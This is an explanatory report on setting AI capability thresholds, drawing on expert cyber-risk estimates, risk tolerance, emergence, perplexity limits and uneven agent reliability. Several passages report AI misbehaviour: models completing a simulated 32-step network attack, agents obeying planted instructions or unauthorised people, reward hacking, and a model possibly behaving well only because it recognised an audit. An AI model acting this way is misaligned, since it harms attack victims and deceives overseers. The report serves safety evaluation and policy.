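For small-business ransomware, the human experts estimated a much larger increase in losses than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. A few very high values pulled the average of the human results above at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes, so a threshold based on average loss could be much stricter than one based on the median. The human experts were least certain about models more capable than any they had seen, which is where a developer would most want to set a threshold in advance.

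Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. The individual answers give further reason for caution. One expert's estimate for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure for attackers without AI. Another expert gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The researchers also acknowledge that the experts could all have been far from the truth even if they had agreed.

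Murray and colleagues defend using such uncertain numbers because explicit figures let experts find exactly where they disagree, which verbal descriptions do not. A company that sets its threshold at "significantly increase" is also guessing about attempts and damage, but nobody can check its guess. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), adds that America's nuclear regulator successfully uses expert estimates of power plant risks. The pilot also acknowledges that many AI risks have never occurred before, which limits how far this precedent applies.

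Another criticism is that benchmark scores are the wrong input. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubted that the scores of Anthropic's Mythos Preview were good evidence of the model's potential impact, and guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than modelling. The researchers replied that relying on two benchmarks was probably their main limitation, and that some experts had found the tasks irrelevant to the stage of attack they were estimating. The researchers were working to add other evidence, such as tests on simulated networks and records of incidents.

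GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked experts about a specific capability instead of a score. They estimated how much damage worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, would do in 2026 if the capability were widely available. In that scenario, their median probability of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more roughly tripled, and expected annual damages rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and GovAI considers all the estimates highly uncertain.

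Even so, such a wide range can be enough for a decision. Suppose the capability doubled annual damages from $10 billion to $20 billion, at the low end of the range. For a developer that tolerates an increase of $1 billion a year, that would be ten times the limit, and more precise estimates would not change the decision. If the limit were $15 billion, the estimates could not settle the question, because a doubling would stay within it and a fivefold rise would not. GovAI concludes only that companies should test for the capability and consider safeguards if it emerges. Its experts disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would work best.

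### Who decides how much harm is acceptable

Even with perfect risk estimates, someone would still have to choose how much risk to tolerate, and regulators in other industries have set very different limits. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits ranging from one in a million per year, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion per year, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. These limits differ by a factor of 100,000, so the choice of tolerance could move a capability threshold much further than the disagreements among SaferAI's experts could.

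To set risk limits, regulators have sometimes looked at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, or weighed costs against benefits, but most seem to have copied limits from elsewhere. Britain's nuclear industry uses two limits. The annual risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI developer could derive a capability threshold from each limit. A model between the two thresholds would need every reasonable safeguard, and a model above the higher one could not be released unless safeguards brought the risk down.

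Many people would object to a company deciding how much harm others must bear. Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives, and they want companies to set the tolerance only until regulators do. Every release already accepts some level of risk, even if the company refuses to name a tolerance.

The need for a common limit is clearest when several companies release similar models. If each company counts only the harm it adds to what its competitors will cause anyway, each can use the others' recklessness to justify its own. OpenAI's exception, which lets it relax its safeguards after a competitor's release, carries some of this risk despite its conditions.

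A regulator could not do the whole calculation alone, because companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and weaknesses in national defences. Companies also have an incentive to underestimate the risk when a release depends on the estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having outside assessors each estimate only one step. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps someone acquire a pathogen, and another how much it helps them release it. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to aim for a convenient total.

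In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts who should set thresholds. In autumn 2024 they invited 268 members of an OECD expert network and 111 other AI researchers. Of these, 166 took part, rating 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). About 127 answered the questions on who should set thresholds.

| Who should set thresholds | Mean rating |
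|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | +1.08 |

The experts clearly rejected leaving thresholds to companies, as California's law does, but were less clear about the alternative. In the example given for the "together" option, governments set outer limits and companies set individual thresholds within them. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues propose, yet the option's average rating was neutral. Panels may have been popular partly because they include everyone, and the statement did not specify who would decide if the members disagreed.

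The experts moderately favoured basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (+0.54). Private-sector respondents were about neutral (−0.08), while the others were in favour (+0.70). The experts averaged exactly zero on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically rule out a release, mainly because they did not trust current risk estimates.

These results are suggestive at best. The sample was not random, Schuett also co-wrote the paper on risk thresholds, and the survey included no question about whether thresholds were the right tool. The statement with the most support, out of 98, was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (+1.56). Verifying a threshold derived from a tolerance would presumably require seeing the estimates of attempts, success and damage as well as the final number.

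## Whether dangerous capabilities appear suddenly

Deriving a threshold from a tolerated level of harm requires estimating the capability level at which the chance of harm starts to rise, and how steeply it rises. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether new abilities grow steadily or appear all at once, and much of the disagreement is about what to measure.

### Emergent abilities and the scoring reply

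Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. In one of their examples, small versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, got almost no three-digit additions right. Scores barely changed as the models grew, then rose sharply at about 13 billion weights. The ability to plan a cyberattack could appear in the same way.

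*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring method often creates the apparent jump in ability. Suppose an answer has five digits and is marked correct only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right 60 percent of the time scores about 8 percent, while one that gets each digit right 90 percent of the time scores about 59 percent. With credit for each correct digit, the scores would be 60 and 90 percent.

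The researchers tested this by rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic according to how many pieces of each answer were wrong. The scores then improved smoothly with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave full marks or none on multiple-choice questions. They also produced apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by using suitably strict scoring.

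This explains many of the early examples but doesn't rule out sudden abilities, and the paper doesn't claim that it does. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual improvement. A smooth measure is also easier to find once an ability has appeared. A sum can obviously be scored digit by digit, but a tester may not know which smaller skills make up a new kind of cyberattack until a model has carried one out.

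### The arithmetic of a 32-step attack

The same effect is much stronger in long tasks, such as the 32-step attack described earlier. If a model completes each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The table shows this probability and the average number of steps completed, assuming that the first failed step ends the attempt.

| Reliability per step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
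|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

The average number of steps roughly triples between the first row and the last, while the chance of finishing rises more than twentyfold. One more percentage point of reliability adds about 1 point to the chance of finishing when reliability is around 90 percent, but about 17 points when it is around 98 percent.

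The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, was the first to finish the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer saved version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10.

Under the formula, a model that completes 16 steps on average is about 95.3 percent reliable per step. A model that finishes 3 attempts in 10 is 96.3 percent reliable per step, and one that finishes 6 in 10 is 98.4 percent reliable. A gain of about three percentage points per step could therefore separate a model that gets halfway on average from one that usually finishes. The two versions of Mythos Preview had only ten attempts each, so the difference between them could also be luck.

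The formula fits Opus 4.6 less well. At 95.3 percent per step, the model should have finished about 22 percent of its attempts, yet no model before Mythos Preview had finished one. This may be because the steps are not equally hard. If 31 steps are nearly certain and one is very difficult, the chance of finishing is roughly the chance of passing the difficult one. The chance of finishing then rises no faster than the chance of passing that step, and multiplying the steps together adds almost nothing to the jump.

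Steps can also affect one another. A model that misreads the layout of a network early on may struggle with everything that follows. Suppose it understands the layout in half of its attempts. In those attempts it completes each step 99 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent in the others. Its average reliability per step is 95 percent, but it finishes the task in 39 percent of attempts, twice as often as the formula predicts.

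The formula also assumes that a failed step ends the attempt, but a real attacker can often notice a mistake and try again. If a model gets two independent tries at each step, 90 percent reliability per try becomes 99 percent per step, and the chance of finishing rises from 3 percent to 72 percent. Learning to recover from errors could therefore produce a jump even if the model got no better at any single step. But retries also make the chance of finishing rise over a wider range of skill. With two tries per step, it is 5 percent when each try is 70 percent reliable and 27 percent when each is 80 percent reliable, so a developer who tracks the reliability of single tries would have more opportunity to notice the rise.

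The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What I learned this week*, explains Mythos Preview's cyber ability in a similar way. Earlier models could find individual flaws in software, whereas Mythos could combine five flaws into one working attack that needed all of them. He argues that any jump probably came from the combinatorial nature of cyberattacks rather than an above-trend increase in intelligence. He says his notes are rough, and he offers no measurements. But the arithmetic of the five-digit answer applies here too, so raising the chance of handling each flaw from 60 to 90 percent would raise the chance of a complete attack from 8 to 59 percent.

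### When only the completed task does harm

Jumps in capability are still a concern when the harm is also all-or-nothing, though Schaeffer and colleagues' reply is sometimes taken to mean otherwise. An intruder who completes 31 of the 32 steps in a ransomware attack on a hospital, but fails at the last, has not locked any files, and the hospital can carry on treating patients. Partial credit would give that attempt 97 percent. All-or-nothing scoring is the better guide to damage here, and the jump it shows is a real jump in harm.

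Some attacks do damage before they are complete. An intruder might copy patient records at step 20 and sell them even if the rest of the attack fails. Expected harm then rises more gradually with capability than the chance of completing the attack does. Whether a jump in scores matters therefore depends on the harm scenario, and a developer has to work out which steps cause damage by themselves.

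Partial credit is more useful for forecasting. A developer who records only completed attacks might see several models in a row fail and learn little. If the developer also counted the steps each model completed, they would see the average rise from 9 to 15 and could estimate how much more improvement would make success likely.

Such a forecast can still be far off where the curve is steep. If testers put reliability at 97 percent per step, give or take one point, the chance of finishing could be anywhere from 27 to 52 percent. The simulated network also had no active defenders, who might make particular steps much harder in a real attack. A developer can learn from counting steps that a dangerous level is near, but not exactly where it is.

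### Perplexity as a measure of progress

Testers can count the steps in an attack when those steps are known, but they would need a more general measure for abilities that nobody has thought to test. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a candidate in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The proposed measure is how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a very large body of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning and other methods to draw out and direct what it has learned.

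A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Testers take text that the model has not trained on and look up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability given to each correct token)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score 0, so lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to this score. Researchers also call the log-perplexity the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss. OpenAI measures the loss on part of its own codebase.

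The middle column of the table converts each score into a typical probability for the correct token, using a geometric mean.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI reports at this level |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
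| about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further transformative abilities expected, of an unknown kind |

OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year. When it switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions began to arrive one after another. Pachocki expects that something similar could happen in AI research as soon as 2027, with models producing many improvements to pretraining in quick succession.

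He also acknowledges that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels. Falling log-perplexity may be a sign that new abilities are coming, but it does not show which ones. A developer trying to prevent cyberattacks on hospitals could not have told from a score of 0.8 that cyber ability was about to matter.

The strength of the link between the scores and the abilities is also uncertain. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts OpenAI's account of the mathematical breakthrough but doubts that this account shows the lower score caused the breakthrough. Almost everything about these models improves over time, so any measure of progress will correlate with new abilities. The table also contains only a few levels, chosen after OpenAI knew what its models could do. A stronger test would be to predict the level at which a particular ability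 will appear, but OpenAI says it does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

Log-perplexity has recently begun to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

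OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to AI doing the research. Mowshowitz reports two doubts about the curve's shape. The figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, also suspects the shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, but possible partly because OpenAI used only a small amount of test text.

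A model's intelligence might grow by larger and larger amounts even while its log-perplexity falls steadily. No model can predict text perfectly, because some of it is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low the score can go. OpenAI expects progress on the measure to slow near that limit, and each small improvement there to correspond to a larger gain in intelligence. A gap of 0.02 that was harmless at 0.90 might then matter a lot at 0.70.

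### A shared limit on perplexity

OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach a stated milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to monitoring a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, took up the call for shared limits around 1 December. The proposal contains no number for the first limit and no date, as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

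A perplexity limit would be an unusual capability threshold because it is not tied to a harm scenario. It has some of the convenience of a compute threshold, since developers can measure it early, before reinforcement learning begins, and it should track ability more closely than compute does. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's SB 53 uses that figure as its threshold, which would miss some of the most capable models in the world.

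Comparing losses across developers is harder because they train on different data, test on different text and divide it into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well. One developer's software cuts the text into 250 tokens, with an average loss of 0.80 per token, and the other's cuts it into 200 tokens, with an average loss of 1.00. The total loss is 200 in both cases, but the second model looks worse. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes would remove this difference.

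Microsoft showed that developers can compare models directly when they cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, using the same tokens, and reported a loss of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said this was close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. He also said other developers might need to report losses per byte, and the industry would need other test texts because Microsoft's access to OpenAI's was a special case. A shared text would be a less reliable test if developers trained on it, deliberately or by accident.

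A more serious objection is that perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own loss figures in reply to OpenAI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. To show the first, he compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. 机器之心 gives these figures from his charts:

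| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was far more capable. The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning, which taught o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own scale, while their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

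OpenAI had already acknowledged that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still produce an abrupt gain in a dangerous ability through later training. Such a limit is especially weak against sudden failure unless developers also test the finished model.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the limit. They could, for instance, change how training winds down or add other training goals, which would raise the measured loss without making the finished model worse. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so developers would lose little by doing this. By contrast, to make a model look worse on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

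The third concerns how developers would respond to an agreement that capped pretraining. They might use smaller base models and much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of environments for this training, and a badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to put scores ahead of what its users want. In Anthropic's automated audits, where lower scores mean less misbehaviour, its smallest recent model scored 3.19 and its largest 2.67, with two others in between. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, so it might have behaved well only for the audit.

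In reply to the third objection, OpenAI argues that limiting pretraining could preserve a useful safeguard, because models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that lower loss has this effect, but he expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well, and considers it riskier to limit pretraining alone. He would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

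Kaplan's objections are stronger against a single perplexity limit than against publishing the figures. A sudden fall in loss could prompt closer testing even if nobody knew which abilities to expect. But a developer that waited for such a fall would have missed the move from GPT-4o to o3.

### Google DeepMind's argument for continuity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argued that large jumps in AI's general capabilities are unlikely if computing power and research effort grow smoothly. The claim is about capability relative to these inputs rather than calendar time, so progress could still be very fast. If the assumption holds, developers can work by trial and error, finding the flaws in their safety methods on one model before a much more capable one arrives.

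Broad measures mostly support this picture. Epoch AI, which produces the Capabilities Index, found that the best score on the index has risen in a straight line, by about 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Progress had sped up by about 90 percent earlier that year. Such a change makes the trend steeper without a sudden jump, and a developer could still see where scores were heading.

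Mythos Preview is the main candidate for a gap. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, used the index to argue that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. But gaps between released models can be misleading, because the public does not see what developers build in between. In November 2026, METR reported on its study of Anthropic's internal data, which included unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single step at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. With the internal models included, the data look more like a general acceleration.

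Kaplan's charts show that Anthropic's strongest released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on its index, and that an unreleased model from November scored 186.3. If Anthropic released the November model next, outsiders would see a rise of 6.9 points. Anthropic's staff had a model that scored 181.8 in September, so they would have seen a smaller rise of 4.5 points. A developer that checks a threshold only at release could therefore see a jump that more frequent testing during development would have divided into smaller steps.

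METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. This is compatible with Google DeepMind's argument, since work done by AI counts as research effort. But it makes the argument less reassuring, because if capability grows twice as fast, a developer has half as long to respond between an alert threshold and the capability threshold above it. Outsiders cannot test the argument directly, because Anthropic removed much of the analysis of the speedup's causes from the published report.

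A gradual change can also leave people unsure whether a developer has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the policy alongside her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic already appeared to have crossed it. A developer can cross such a threshold without any single model being the turning point, and people can easily disagree about whether it has when an estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times.

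Measurement error makes it harder to establish whether capabilities jump or improve smoothly, and it can be largest when a new model appears to have jumped ahead. METR estimates how long a task each model can complete, measured in human working time. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice that of the best model two months earlier. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The interval was wide because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few to show the limit of its ability.

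The 2026 evidence therefore does little to weaken Google DeepMind's claim about general capability. It is much less reassuring about particular dangers, because an index averages over many abilities and a model can be far better at some than others. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems after a single upgrade, and models went from never finishing AISI's simulated attack to finishing it more than half the time within two versions of Mythos Preview. A developer whose threshold concerns one kind of attack needs to measure progress on that attack, since the chance of completing it could change suddenly while the general index rises steadily.

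## How a capable system can fail in one narrow region

An average score can hide complete failure on one kind of task, just as a general index can hide a sudden gain in one kind of attack. Suppose a company tests an AI system on 1,000 invoices. The system always fails on invoices that mix two currencies and gets all the others right. Only 5 of the 1,000 mix currencies, so it scores 99.5 percent. At a freight firm where 20 percent of invoices mix currencies, the same system would get 80 percent right, and it would fail every time for an employee who handles only those invoices.

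The overall score is a weighted average:

overall success = sum over regions of (share of tasks in the region × success rate there)

The system's success rate on each type of invoice is the same in the test and at the freight firm, but the share of each type differs. Mixed-currency invoices make up only 0.5% of the test, so failing all of them would lower the score by half a percentage point, and a random sample of 100 test invoices would probably contain none.

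### Gaps between known answers

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has called this unevenness "jagged intelligence". In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) treats it as an information problem, because users can find out how good a system is overall but not how good it is at their particular task.

Gans's model places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer to each task is a number, and the answers follow a Brownian motion, a random path that never jumps but is rough at every scale. Neighbouring tasks therefore tend to have similar answers, though a short step can still change the answer a lot. The AI has the right answer at points scattered randomly along the line, with an average density of λ. Between two of these points it makes the best possible estimate, which is a straight line from one known answer to the next. For a task at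 distance a from the known point on one side and b from the one on the other:

expected squared error = ab / (a + b)

The error is 0.5 in the middle of a gap 2 units long and 2 in the middle of a gap 8 units long.

Users meet the long gaps more often than a simple average suggests. Gans compares the system to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80 percent of the walk on the long spans, so the span under them averages 6.8 metres. When the known points are randomly scattered, the expected error on a user's task is 1/(3λ), exactly double the 1/(6λ) calculated from the average gap.

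A user who cannot see the gaps must use the system for every task or not at all. Gans sets the value of using it at 1 − error/q, where q is the error at which the system becomes useless to that user. The system is worth adopting only if q is at least 1/(3λ). A user who relied on the average gap would adopt a system with half as many known points as they need.

Adding known points lowers the error or leaves it unchanged, but the system stays just as uneven. Doubling the number of pylons under the bridge shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but people still spend 80 percent of the walk on the longer ones. Knowing where the gaps are can help more than adding points. A user who could see the error in advance and skip the bad tasks would gain about 0.34 per task, out of a maximum of 1, at the point where a user without this information gains nothing on average.

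Gans's reasoning about ordinary customers also applies to attackers. An attacker who can easily check a model's output, for instance by running the exploit it wrote, can throw away the failures and use the rest. A model could therefore be too unreliable for a hospital to adopt but still be useful to someone attacking the hospital.

The model is theoretical, and Gans does not fit it to data from real systems. In the model, error rises and falls smoothly between known points, so it explains why performance is uneven but not why a system might fail completely just past some boundary.

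### Errors near a boundary

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* studies a game small enough to check every position. In each round, four records each add a weight to one of five slots. The lower layer is the total in each slot. The upper layer uses only the first slot's total, which controls a hidden switch. A total of 12 or less turns the switch off, 24 or more turns it on, and anything in between leaves it as it was. The switch sets the odds for the next board, and a network has to predict those odds. The same board can require different predictions, depending on earlier rounds.

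Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained small networks on the prediction alone. A simple classifier could then recover the first slot's total from the networks' internal states on 97 to 98 percent of boards. For the other four slots, which the prediction never needs, it succeeded on only 5 to 10 percent of boards, fewer than before training.

The networks' average error was at most 0.0003 bits, far below the pass mark of 0.01. But on some specially constructed sequences of boards, their predicted odds were off by about 0.25. That is the difference between the odds for "on" and the odds for "off", so the networks were about as wrong as if they had the switch in the wrong position.

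Tsiokos then tested three later networks on all 24,435 possible sets of totals. Only 930 of these have a first-slot total within one unit of a cutoff, but most of the misread boards were among them.

| Network | Misread, all boards | Misread, boards near a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 (0.2%) | 57 (6%) |
| 2 | 328 (1.3%) | 289 (31%) |
| 3 | 87 (0.4%) | 87 (9%) |

A likely reason is that a small mistake about the total is harmless at 18 but changes the answer at 12. When a rule's answer changes abruptly at a threshold, a slight inaccuracy can cause complete failure within a narrow range.

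Training on more boards at the cutoffs did not reliably fix the misreads, but giving networks the exact totals nearly eliminated them. In another experiment, Tsiokos started with a component that computed every total correctly and trained it further on the prediction alone. After a single update with a standard training method, the component was right in only 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test cases across three runs. If larger models behave similarly, a developer could create a local failure with a minor update, and a test done before the update would not reveal it.

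That is far from certain, because the networks had about 40,000 adjustable weights and played one kind of game. The experiments do suggest that gaps in training data, the explanation closest to Gans's model, only partly account for the errors. Networks trained on identical data made very different numbers of errors depending on how the totals reached the part of the network that made the prediction. Tsiokos could not explain 19 of the 42 failed sequences examined in detail.

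### Failing always and failing sometimes

Two agents (AI systems that carry out tasks using tools) might both succeed 60 percent of the time. One solves the same 60 of 100 tasks on every run and never solves the other 40. The other has a 60 percent chance on each task. The first agent's failures are local, so its owner can learn to avoid them, while the second could fail at any task. But the second is more useful to an attacker who can keep trying, because five independent attempts would give it a 99 percent chance of solving any given task at least once.

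In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure an agent's consistency by running each task several times. If an agent solves a task in a fraction p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in three of five runs scores 0.04.

Consistency is one of their four dimensions of reliability. Robustness is how well performance holds up when someone rewords the instructions, a tool fails or a data format changes. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm this does. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks.

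Reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy over those two years. It improved moderately on customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Many models still did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. Recent models' stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely on average, but on the general tasks it did not distinguish their successes from their failures noticeably better than before. Users would need that distinction to skip the tasks a model would fail, as they do in Gans's model.

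The size of the gap between accuracy and reliability depends partly on what the researchers chose to measure. Their overall score includes whether an agent takes its actions in the same order each time and how much its costs vary, and both may matter little for a dangerous capability. They also tested each set of tasks with only one software setup.

In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) tested AI agents on 618 tasks in simulated apps, such as email and payments, and added up to four hazards to each task. The hazards were a request from someone other than the user to change the task, an instruction planted in a record, a message asking for an action in an app the task doesn't involve, and an app error that doesn't show whether an action went through. The average pass rate of 16 models fell from 69.5 percent to 31.3 percent when every applicable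 hazard was present.

Lia and Roy Dipta divide such losses into capability losses, where the model no longer solves a task in any of four attempts, and reliability losses, where it still solves the task in some attempts but not all. For example, a model might solve nine of ten tasks every time until hazards cut its pass rate from 90 to 60 percent. The drop is purely a capability loss if the model now solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four, and purely a reliability loss if it still solves each of the nine sometimes but none every time.

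All 13 models that made four attempts lost more capability than reliability. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 92.5 percent of the original tasks in a single attempt. With the hazards present, it solved only 44 percent in at least one of four attempts. An average would hide this drop if hazards were rare. For example, with hazards in 1 percent of tasks, Sol's pass rate would still be about 92 percent.

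Models may still be capable of solving some of the lost tasks, because a model with a 20 percent chance of solving a task will fail four times in a row 41 percent of the time. Many failures also came from agents obeying the wrong person, which is weak evidence about whether they could have done the work.

The division is still useful for setting thresholds, because dangerous abilities and safeguards need different pass criteria. Testers should count a dangerous task as solved if the model completes it at least once, since a model that completes an attack in one attempt out of four has a dangerous ability. They should count a request as blocked only if the safeguard stops it every time, since one that blocks the attack in three attempts out of four has failed.

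### Evidence of gradual decline

Some systems get worse gradually as conditions become less familiar. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) tested five image classifiers on 1,000 photographs damaged in ten ways, such as by blur, noise and darkening, at ten levels of severity. Accuracy mostly declined gradually as the damage increased, but in some cases it dropped more suddenly. Lohn also cited a speech-recognition system that got about 5 percent of words wrong on clear recordings, 23 percent with Indian accents and 43 percent with simulated background noise. Human listeners got about 6, 22 and 31 percent wrong on the same recordings.

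Lohn concluded that critics had exaggerated how brittle AI was, and that its ordinary error rate was a bigger obstacle to using it in critical systems. The best image classifiers misclassified more than one in 100 images. For a system classifying ten images a second, even a lenient aviation standard of one failure per 1,000 hours would allow only about one error in 36 million images.

The classifier could fail suddenly on individual photographs even though the curve for all 1,000 is gradual. It might recognise a particular dog perfectly up to one level of blur and not at all at the next. If that level differs from photograph to photograph, the average will decline smoothly. Lohn also set deliberate attacks aside as a partly separate problem. Unlike snow, an attacker looks for the pattern most likely to confuse a camera.

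Newer tests give some support to Lohn's view. Most of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested did nearly as well when tools failed at random or data formats changed. The results from Lia and Roy Dipta are more mixed. The unclear error message alone reduced models' successes by about a fifth on average, but it barely affected Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (from 96.6 to 96.2 percent) or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Neither group raised the severity of a disturbance step by step, as Lohn did, so their results show that some agents cope with certain disturbances, but not whether worse ones would cause a gradual decline or a sudden collapse.

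### One dangerous route, one weak spot

Local strengths and weaknesses create two problems for a capability threshold. A model can be below the threshold on average but above it on one route to harm. A safeguard can also hold everywhere except in one region. As with jailbreaks, an attacker needs to find only one such region and could then direct nearly all their requests there, even if it made up very little of the test.

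A model's resistance to manipulation can depend heavily on the kind of manipulation. With all the hazards present, Claude Fable 5.1 followed planted instructions in 0.3 percent of runs but obeyed a person with no authority over the task in 36 percent. A developer who had tested only planted instructions would have considered the model almost immune to manipulation.

Invented numbers can illustrate the first problem. Suppose a network has three routes in, each with three necessary steps. For simplicity, assume the steps are independent. A developer will release a model only if its chance of completing an attack is below 30 percent.

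| Route | Success at each step | Mean of the steps | Weakest step | Chance of completing the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99%, 99%, 15% | 71% | 15% | 15% |
| B | 65%, 70%, 75% | 70% | 65% | 34% |
| C | 20%, 20%, 20% | 20% | 20% | 1% |

The mean chance across the routes is about 17 percent, so the model would stay under a limit on the mean. But an attacker can choose route B, where the chance is 34 percent. Averaging each route's steps is also misleading, because it makes route A look slightly more dangerous than route B.

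### What to limit

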